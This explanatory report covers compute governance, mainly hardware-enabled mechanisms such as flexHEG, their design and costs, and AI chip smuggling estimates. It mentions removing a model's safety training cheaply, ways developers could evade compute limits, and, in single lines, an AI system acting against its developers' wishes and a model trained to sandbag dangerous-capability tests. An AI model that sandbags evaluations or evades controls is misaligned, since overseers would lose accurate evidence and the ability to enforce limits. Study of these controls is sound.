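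These are good reasons to distrust a mechanism that nobody has tried to break, but they don't show that every design would fail. Rohlf discussed the two proposals in general terms and did not test a chip. He suggested some defences himself, including a separate security processor that erases its contents when it detects tampering. Another was a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a unique fingerprint from tiny manufacturing differences, so an attacker would have to break each chip separately.

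### Warnings from supporters of compute governance

Supporters had published many of their own doubts by then. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 colleagues released *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* on 14 February 2024. They came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other organisations. Heim had also co-written RAND's January paper. The 19 authors disagreed considerably about which of the policies they described would be desirable.

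They described three things a government can do with control over compute: see who is developing AI, influence who gets the resources for it, and enforce rules. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could help mainly with seeing who is developing AI and enforcing rules.

| Mechanism | Possible benefit | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| International chip registry | Shows how much compute each owner has | A corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the records |
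| Monitoring of chips' work | Reassures rivals about what large clusters are doing | It could expose personal data and trade secrets |
| Limits on connections between chips | Prevents very large training runs without banning chip sales | It could slow harmless work |
| Remote enforcement | Stops or slows chips whose owners break the rules | Hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could turn it on important infrastructure |
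| Approval by several parties | Prevents anyone from starting a dangerous run alone | Each party could also block useful research |

The case for monitoring rests partly on the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength put pressure on the United States to build more missiles. Rivals who can see only the size of each other's data centres might make a similar mistake about AI. But a chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions, and it is hard to tell from these what a program is for. Sastry and colleagues suggested looking for patterns across a whole cluster. For example, serving users requires constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored nearby.

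Sastry and colleagues were most cautious about enforcement through the chip. They called it "highly speculative", said its feasibility was unproven and offered their examples as directions for research. If approval by several parties were required, chips would run a large job only after every party had signed it digitally, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Sastry and colleagues thought only extreme circumstances might justify this. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and a developer might consider those details too sensitive to share.

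Some dangerous models need too little compute for any of these mechanisms to catch them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a language model whose weights Meta had published. The resulting model answered most harmful requests. Better algorithms will make such cases more common, so Sastry and colleagues wanted society to prepare defences first, using the more powerful, governed chips.

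They recommended five safeguards for any policy that controls compute:

1. Leave out consumer devices and small-scale computing.
2. Collect as little information as possible, perhaps only a single yes or no about whether a computation followed the rules.
3. Use the controls only for harms too large to put right afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
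5. Write legal protections into the policy, such as public consultation, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

The first safeguard was easy to defend in 2024. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also wrote that renting enough compute for 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond a university laboratory or a start-up. That figure was too low. If an H100 works at 30% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second and costs $5.60 an hour, as they assumed, the run would cost about $520 million. A run one-fifth as large, about the size they gave for GPT-4, would cost roughly $105 million. The higher cost strengthens their point that the executive order's threshold would not affect small users.

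They also called for pilot studies before governments relied on any of this. Their model was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union showed that seismic instruments could detect nuclear tests.

### What hardware adds to ordinary law

In a separate essay on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms, Heim asked what they add to ordinary regulation. Inside the United States, they may add very little. Most developers rent their chips, and three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the market outside China. A government can order those companies to identify their customers, report large jobs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues noted that cloud companies could enforce such limits with ordinary software, though regulators should make the decisions because the companies profit from renting out more compute.

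A hardware mechanism becomes more useful when a chip leaves the domestic legal system, because it stays with the chip and keeps working under a new owner, even one beyond the reach of American courts. It could also apply a penalty automatically, which would make the penalty more certain and save the cost of sending inspectors. Hardware therefore has a stronger role in export controls and treaties than in domestic law, although attackers in those settings are also likely to have a state's resources.

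In his essay, Heim also distinguished the goals of a policy from the features of a chip. A security feature can guarantee something narrow, such as that a chip is running approved firmware or has not used up its allowance. Sastry and colleagues similarly wrote in a footnote that no mechanism can distinguish "good AI" from "bad AI". But a chip can make a training run more expensive, delay it or perhaps block training on biological data. Policymakers must first decide which danger they want to prevent, and then whether one of those effects would prevent it. For example, a limit on connections between chips might delay a very large model, but it would not stop someone from using a smaller one to plan a cyberattack.

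### How long old chips would matter

Heim was also concerned about how long chips without the mechanism would stay in use. Large cloud companies typically assume that their AI chips will last four to six years, while others expect two or three, according to an article in *The Economist* described in the newsletter The Chip Letter. These are accounting assumptions made by companies that can buy replacements. An owner who cannot legally buy new chips has good reason to keep old ones running longer.

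How long the transition takes also depends on how fast sales grow. The table shows what would happen to the older chips if annual sales stayed constant or doubled every year, assuming that chips last exactly five years and that every new chip has the mechanism from a certain date.

| Years after the start date | Old chips' share of all chips, constant sales | Old chips' share, doubling sales | Old chips still working, doubling sales |
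|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 52% |

Rapid growth quickly makes old chips a small share of the total, but most of them still work. Of a million chips at the start, about 770,000 would still work three years later in the doubling case. By the earlier estimate, 32,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, so a country could reach that threshold with a small fraction of its old stock. The newest models would probably need more compute by then. Old chips would therefore be a bigger problem for an agreement that sets a fixed limit on training compute than for one meant to stop anyone from getting ahead of the frontier.

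*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects a substantial period in which much of the world's compute lies outside any hardware scheme. To counter smuggling, it suggests export-control enforcement, supply-chain tracking and, where necessary, inspections. Shavit had proposed similar measures for chips without logging. Both proposals therefore rely mostly on record-keeping and physical inspections to address the weakest part of a hardware scheme.

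### Paying for prototypes and attacks

By 2025 some funders wanted to move from discussion to working devices. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a total of $2 million to $10 million, with expressions of interest due by 6 June. Even the upper figure was small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars developers were spending on training models. But it could pay for prototypes, especially because Longview preferred mechanisms that owners could add to existing Nvidia chips through firmware or extra equipment. Longview wanted designs that people could put into use within one to five years.

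Location verification was one of four kinds of device that had priority. It times a chip's replies to servers at known places and is accurate to within about 100 to 500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. An early prototype existed, but it relied on the host computer's processor, which the chip's owner controls. Longview Philanthropy wanted Nvidia's own hardware to sign the replies instead.

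It also called for prototypes of the offline licences that RAND and Petrie had described, and sensors for inferring a chip's workload from its power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson's 2026 experiment with an H200's supply current is an example of such sensing.

The fourth device, a secure rate limiter, would protect a model's weights from theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying 300 gigabytes of weights would take about 35 days, but the connection could still carry around 25,000 words or word fragments a second, enough to serve text to many users. AI companies already want to prevent such thefts, so they might be more willing to buy a rate limiter than to accept a licence that can stop their chips from working.

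Longview Philanthropy also offered money for physical protection. An enclosure might contain a fine electrical mesh that detects a cut and erases the chip's secret keys. The enclosure would have to let heat out and allow technicians to make repairs. Designers had not settled whether it should surround one chip or a whole rack. Other grants would pay experts to attack the new devices and the security features of chips such as the H100. The most important discoveries would be flaws that a manufacturer can fix only in its next generation of chips.

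### Where critics and supporters agreed

By this stage critics and supporters agreed on much of the engineering. Both expected states to attack the mechanisms, and both saw chips already on sale as a serious gap. Neither CNAS nor Sastry and colleagues wanted to put controls in ordinary consumer devices. Supporters also accepted that on-chip mechanisms would not be enough on their own. Longview Philanthropy suggested combining them with inspections, tamper-proof cameras, rules against moving chips or taking them offline, and diplomatic penalties for suspected tampering.

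People still disagreed about how good a mechanism had to be. Rohlf thought one in an adversary's hands would need to be nearly perfect to have lasting value, whereas Longview Philanthropy thought it only had to make tampering less attractive than the alternatives. In December 2024 CNAS pointed to successful commercial uses, including a system that lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, but Google owns those chips and wants the check to work.

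The disagreement narrows once the adversary is specified. Longview Philanthropy used CNAS's three levels of adversary and believed that regulators could check ordinary companies without hardware-enabled mechanisms, and that nobody could reliably stop an openly adversarial state. It thought the mechanisms had the most promise against covert adversaries. Yet it listed export-control enforcement first among the uses it hoped to support, even though a state laboratory using smuggled chips is not a covert adversary.

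## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 four researchers proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a device for AI chips that several governments could jointly control and that would resist attacks even by a state. It would check a chip's computations against agreed rules and could block those that broke them. Anyone could inspect its design, and governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

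The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, who was then working at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report published online in September, gave the first full design. James Petrie and Onni Aarne, two of the four who wrote it, had already worked on the earlier kind of control. Petrie had designed an offline licence, and Aarne had co-written CNAS's January report.

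### Why one government's controls were not enough

An operating licence lets its issuer decide how long a chip in another country keeps working. That may be acceptable for an export control, but two rival powers trying to limit AI together would each refuse to depend on the other's regulator. Petrie and colleagues pointed out that countries negotiating such agreements usually lack a third party they all trust to check compliance. They wanted the device to do the checking instead.

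They also thought nobody could predict which rules AI would need. A fixed limit on the connections between chips, like the one BIS suggested in 2023, becomes less useful as developers learn to train over slower links. A device that runs general-purpose code could enforce a different rule later.

A short memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), made this flexibility one of two essential requirements. The other was that nobody could bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without making the chip permanently useless. The memo argued that punishing a violation might be pointless if it had already caused a catastrophe.

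In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad divides control of the chip between its owner and the governing authority. The owner keeps confidentiality and integrity, meaning nobody else can secretly read or alter the owner's data, even after later updates. The authority can restrict which computations the chip will run, but only through policies it has disclosed. The device must also work without any outgoing connection, so it cannot secretly report on its owner.

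### The parts of the device

The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip's work and applies the rules. It keeps the details on the device and issues only signed statements, for example that a training run stayed under a limit. Because it is much simpler than an AI chip, its maker could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets, and inspectors could check randomly chosen processors against that design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the successor to the H100. It could then repeat roughly half a per cent of the AI chip's calculations to check the results.

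A secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor. The simpler kind is tamper-evident. The stronger kind contains battery-powered sensors and wipes the device's secret keys if someone breaks in, so the device can no longer sign statements. It might also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge or by igniting a small amount of nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures. The sensors and the destruction mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

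Manufacturers already sell enclosures like this for the small processors that guard cryptographic keys, but AI chips are harder to seal because they give off so much heat. Blackwell chips can give off 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that even a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would run 42°C hotter than the copper's outer surface.

Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but technicians could not replace a broken chip without opening the enclosure. The manufacturer could include spare chips, but an attacker who opened the rack would get access to all the chips in it at once.

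It is doubtful that any enclosure could meet the memo's first requirement. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best available enclosures. Eight months later Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, but did not know the cost per device. At the time only four products held the highest rating in the US government's certification scheme for such hardware, and researchers had broken into an older IBM device of the same kind.

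The third part is the interlock, the connection through which data and instructions enter and leave the AI chip. If the interlock is the only way in, the owner cannot give the chip work that is hidden from the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can also block the connection, which stops the chip without damaging it, and it can encrypt outgoing data to limit which other chips can read the results.

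Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting the slower connection to the host computer about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

Proponents of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees favoured building the first interlock into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Owners can replace this card, and Amazon already designs its own. But chips in the same rack also exchange data over fast links that bypass the card. One guarantee processor might therefore have to monitor a whole server, or read the chips' memory through a connection whose data a sophisticated owner could perhaps falsify.

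### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough members of an approved group had signed it. If a change needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* governments, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. If the device required four signatures out of five, for example, no government could change the rules or prevent a change alone, but any two together could block a change.

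An update could also change who signs or how many signatures are required, so one country could start the scheme and admit others later. Some changes, such as adjusting a threshold within an agreed range, might need fewer signatures than others, such as replacing all the firmware.

Owners might ignore an update they disliked. To prevent this, the device could require a new licence every three months, which would specify the oldest version of the rules still allowed. Davidad suggested that updates might come as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A one-way data link could deliver the updates without letting any data leave the device.

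### How the design changed

The designers became less ambitious about automatic enforcement between 2024 and 2025, and more willing to rely on inspections.

| | August 2024 memo | 2024 interim report | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Making violations technically impossible | Enforcing rules automatically or proving compliance | Proving compliance, with enforcement optional |
| Response to tampering | The chip becomes permanently useless | The chip disables itself, though tamper evidence may sometimes be enough | Tamper evidence is enough for verification, but not for binding future use |
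| Inspections | Unnecessary | Useful as extra assurance | Probably necessary for early versions |
| Location of the processor | In a sealed chassis with the AI chip | On a separate chip beside each AI chip | Several options, with the network card favoured |
| Target | Convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 | Manufacture at scale in two to four years | Large-scale use by 2027 |

Under the original idea, no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues explained why they had relaxed this. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to check them, so some information would have to reach an outside authority.

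It would also be hard to justify trusting a new device completely before it was widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. These requirements removed one of the memo's main selling points, because Shavit's 2023 scheme had also relied on a register and inspections. FlexHEG would still protect privacy better if the device could check a rule itself, since the owner would not have to show anyone a training transcript.

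### A compute limit from start to finish

Suppose five governments agree that no training run may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations without approval from four of them. A developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 40% of an H100's top speed. A run using all of them would perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. The following procedure combines Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations with the rules described by Petrie and colleagues in 2025.

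The developer first turns off every chip long enough to clear its memory. When the chips restart, each interlock gives itself a new identity number, sets its count to zero and starts counting the operations its chip performs. It could do this by reading the chip's own counters, examining the instructions the chip receives or estimating the number from the power the chip uses. Petrie and Aarne assume that one of these methods will be accurate enough, but engineers would still have to show this.

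Counts from different chips have to follow the data, because a model's weights depend on work done all over the cluster. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a list of every chip that could have contributed to that data and how many operations each had done. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own. If *L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the count that chip *i* has recorded for chip *s*, then chip *j*, on receiving data from chip *i*, sets

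*L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*) = max(*L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*), *L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*))

for every *s*. It keeps the higher figure because counts only go up, so the higher one is more recent. The total behind the data on chip *j* is the sum of its list.

A single running total would not work because it would count some operations twice. The table shows two chips, A and B, passing a result back and forth.

| Event | List on the chip holding the result | Correct total | Single running total |
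|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends the result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

In the last row, A would wrongly add the 3,000 operations it had just received to the 2,000 it had already counted.

Each entry in the list takes about 28 bytes, so the list for 100,000 chips is just under three megabytes. Petrie and Aarne considered even a 30-megabyte list, enough for a million chips, insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The list's size would matter more for small, frequent messages, but some chips could pass on a summary for a whole group.

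The developer might try to evade the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the weights and loading them into a supposedly new run as "training data". The interlock therefore hashes all data that comes from outside the cluster. The chips can use the data only after an auditor confirms having inspected data with that hash, or after a delay of perhaps three months. With that delay, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in steps of 10<sup>26</sup> would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the device would keep a running total.

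When a run finishes, the guarantee processors turn their lists into signed receipts. A detailed receipt might show how many operations each chip contributed to a particular model. The processors can reduce it to a statement that the model with a certain hash took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The other governments receive only this statement and learn nothing about the model's design, its data or the exact size of the run.

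That proof covers only one model, but the governments also want to know that the developer has not trained another in secret. The processors can combine all the receipts for a month, including idle time, and show that they account for the data centre's full capacity. The developer then proves that none of this work belonged to a run above the limit. Proof of learning could not account for a company's other chips in this way. The receipts still cannot account for chips that have no device and are not on any register.

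What happens on the 29th day depends on how the governments have configured the devices. If the devices only verify, the run can continue, but the developer can no longer obtain a receipt showing that the run stayed under the limit. The other governments would have to investigate and decide how to respond. If the devices enforce the rule, the guarantee processors will not combine results whose total would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>, and training stops. The chips still work for other purposes and would disable themselves only if someone physically tampered with them. The run can resume if four governments sign a licence for it.

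A developer could still train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Many models already contain "experts", parts of the network that handle different kinds of input, and separately trained experts don't need to exchange much data. Petrie and colleagues expected smaller experts to perform worse, which would limit what a developer could gain. They suggested setting thresholds low enough to account for this method and having regulators look for many similar training runs at the same time.

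Rules that rely on counting are among the easier ones to enforce because each chip needs to pass on only a short list. To check whether a run used reinforcement learning, the devices might have to record every calculation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of these records a second. 100,000 chips would then produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to store a copy of the whole log for long. The devices would have to analyse the log in pieces, and nobody had worked out how to do this reliably for complicated rules.

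### Uses between rival states

Besides limiting training, the device could let states test each other's models without seeing them. One side would supply secret test questions and the other an encrypted model, and the device would release only the score. Petrie and colleagues report that others have already prototyped this kind of test using existing trusted execution environments. The harder problem is that a developer could train its model to do badly on dangerous tasks so that the score looks reassuring.

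A state ahead in AI might also share a model with a rival to make the rival feel less threatened. The model would run only on the rival's flexHEG chips, with its safeguards in place. The rival could use it privately, and the first state could not withdraw access later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that restricting downloadable models would leave countries that cannot train leading models dependent on foreign cloud companies, and that controls in the hardware could make wide distribution safer. The controls would not reach copies running on ordinary hardware, where many small downloadable models already run.

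Military uses are the most speculative. A device inside a drone might confirm that its software obeys certain limits, but the drone's owner could replace the chip once a war began.

Any agreement would also have to survive the temptation to leave it. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model in which a state that breaks the agreement gains a head start but restarts a dangerous race. They find that the agreement holds if three conditions are met: cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives the same result. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing and keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating is worth

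0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is almost exactly break-even. The result depends heavily on what leaders believe. One who thought the risk of catastrophe negligible, or valued winning at twice the agreement, would have reason to cheat. The device can affect only the first condition, by revealing a violation early enough to keep the cheat's lead small.

### Prototypes and funding

Most published work on flexHEG consists of designs. The 2024 interim report described an effort under way to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit would cost under $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues did not expect the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements and offered it as a starting point for other engineers.

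According to Petrie and Aarne, a prototype had taken detailed measurements of a chip's power use by April 2025. Power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, and it can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing. But a device that measures only power cannot detect which chips are exchanging data or attach a count to that data. The prototype therefore tested a useful sensor, but the counting procedure and the interlock were still only proposals.

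PL Network, a directory of technology teams, lists a group designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would enforce policies on the chip and disable itself after a violation. The group reports that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and raised philanthropic seed funding. It gives no figures for how well the prototypes resisted attack or how much they slowed a chip.

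Some companies had working software for part of the job. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing records of how a model was trained, signed with security keys already in processors and AI chips. An auditor could check the code and data against these records. The software cannot stop the hardware's owner from running other code without it.

Philanthropists and the British government paid for much of the flexHEG work. ARIA commissioned the three 2025 papers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* announced a 2024 grant round specifically for research to show that flexHEG is feasible and bring it closer to practical use. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, gave a possible treaty between the US and China as a reason for funding such devices.

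Petrie and Aarne thought developing a working version compatible with leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million. They divided the project into four parts.

| Part of the project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of the chips' calculations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, and at least 10 more for complex ones |

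The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts and testing them in a data centre. Longview planned to spend at most $10 million on all its hardware projects, which is the bottom of the range for this one.

The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the maturity of the parts with a colour code covering levels 2 to 6 of a standard nine-level scale, and set a goal of at least level 7 for all of them. By late 2026 groups had shown prototypes, but there was no public sign of a complete flexHEG that combined a secure enclosure, an interlock and rules approved by several parties. There also appeared to be no published tests in which one counted a real training run across many chips or survived an attack by experts with a well-equipped laboratory.

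In August, MMEC (2026), an American microelectronics consortium, announced a related military project, GUARD, to develop a secure graphics processor for use in the field, based on existing commercial chips. The project could produce better physical protection for AI chips. However, the announcement describes a device that protects its owner's computations, while flexHEG must also prevent the owner from tampering with the chip.

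### Cost and delay

AI developers have little reason to buy a device that makes their chips slower or more expensive. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers might ordinarily accept an overhead of 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and perhaps 20% with strong political support. Encrypting the fast links could alone exceed 1–2%, though this would not count as extra overhead if companies already wanted the encryption to protect their models from theft. Petrie and colleagues expected commercial demand for this protection to pay for much of the early development.

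The delay is harder to answer, because building the device into new AI chips would take one to four years, and those chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the new chips would finish displacing older ones sometime between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding the device to existing servers could be faster, taking perhaps two to four years if it fitted easily, but data-centre owners and chipmakers would have to cooperate. There is no complete device to install, so the designers' target of large-scale use by 2027 looks out of reach.

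In partial answer, Petrie and colleagues wrote that existing security features, seals and cameras could provide some evidence sooner, and that a few trustworthy machines would be enough for states to test each other's models. They also acknowledged that simpler methods, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, might make flexHEG unnecessary if states trusted each other enough.

### Trust in the manufacturer

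A published design does not prove that a factory followed it. States might also help design the device and plant a weakness for later use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way. A flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot, because engineers cannot check an enclosure mathematically as they can some software.

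Aarne and Petrie would prefer the two sides to design the enclosure jointly, with each justifying every choice to the other. If the two sides cannot cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only when both processors gave the same output. Each side could also build an enclosure, with one inside the other. They think it would be tolerable if this duplication raised the extra cost from 5% to 10%. But if both processors must agree, either side could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Using three processors and accepting the majority output would reduce this risk, if the two sides could agree on who should make the third.

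Designers also have to choose between putting the guarantee processor inside the AI chip and putting it on a separate chip. A processor inside the AI chip is much harder to remove or bypass, but to check it, outsiders would have to examine part of a secret commercial design. A separate processor is easier to inspect, but someone could divert AI chips from the supply chain before the factory attached their guarantee processors. The maker could reduce that risk by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the AI chip would not work without its own guarantee processor.

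### Chips without the device

A country could keep or make chips without the device. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that use them, while national intelligence agencies look for violations. They think consumer graphics processors could probably be exempt. Small groups of unregistered chips would remain, but the two expect these to be too weak to train the most powerful models.

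This answer is weaker against a state that makes its own advanced chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a state could withdraw from an agreement by resuming production without the device. The scheme would at least give other states some warning, because they might notice the factories and the withdrawing state would need time to build up a large stock. But it could not bind such a state permanently, although the memo expressed hope that it could.

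### Control over updates

Whoever controls the rules on the world's AI chips has great power over their owners. Requiring several governments to sign the rules does not protect owners from rules that all of those governments support. If licence renewals need four signatures out of five, any two governments could stop every chip by withholding theirs. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the current rules automatically when the governments disagree.

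Another safeguard is a set of basic rules that nobody can revoke and that a chip could always return to. These rules might allow any work on small clusters, using a limit on outside connections like the one in RAND's fixed set. But if someone found a flaw in the rules, governments could not force owners to install a fix, so a single mistake might let attackers bypass the whole scheme.

Dalrymple originally wanted the device to reject certain future updates, such as one that forced chips to report their location. The designers would have to define every forbidden kind of update in code that nobody could later correct, and Petrie and colleagues doubted that early versions could manage this. Even if they could, the governments setting the rules might not agree to limit their own power. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea was probably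 to drop forced updates and use the devices for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners. Governments would then have to deal with violations themselves.

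## The shift from treaties to chip smuggling, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explained how a chip could prove roughly where it is. This check could not verify a limit on training runs, but it could help the United States find chips that smugglers had taken to China. A year later members of Congress wanted to make it compulsory.

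### Estimates of smuggling

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. The evidence was thin, and included reports of a small underground market in Shenzhen and a video of someone with four H100s. The paper proposed that owners mail randomly chosen chips to a US government office, where staff would check their identity numbers and look for tampering. It did not propose any change to the chips themselves. By the sampling arithmetic that Shavit used, about 230 inspections would give a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of one million.

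Smuggling then seems to have grown quickly. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen said industry sources had told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, although there was no public evidence of any before October 2023. In mid-2024, members of eight smuggling networks gave *The Information* evidence that each network had completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

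CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The estimate comes from a simulation of two routes. On one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large numbers of chips from server makers and send some to China. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one ships, so the simulation repeatedly draws these numbers at random from plausible ranges and records the totals.

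As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, then adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle. Its final figures combine the two results.

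| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

The figures from June 2025 onwards are medians, which is why Epoch AI's estimates for the two years do not add up exactly to its total. If its assumptions are right, each of its ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

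Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026) gives a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, probably taken from Epoch AI's total. The newsletter ChinaTalk had published a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents rather than chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk). Epoch AI's estimate in these units is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

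The estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model to estimate sales within China. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could count at its sites. Courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI compiled the list. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of diversion ever becomes public, and used a median of about 25%.

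Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap could have other causes and covers only one route, but it makes multibillion-dollar smuggling more plausible.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

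### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities had meanwhile been hiding ordinary location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, published in August 2025. Its sources described trackers in servers from makers such as Dell and Supermicro. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS usually takes part in such operations. US customs officers used the same method in 1985, when they put a tracker in a crate of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

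Smugglers knew about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and court papers quote one alleged smuggler telling another to "look for it carefully". Reuters could not establish how often investigators used the devices. Trackers can help investigators build a case against people they already suspect, but they provide no information about the many shipments that nobody suspected.

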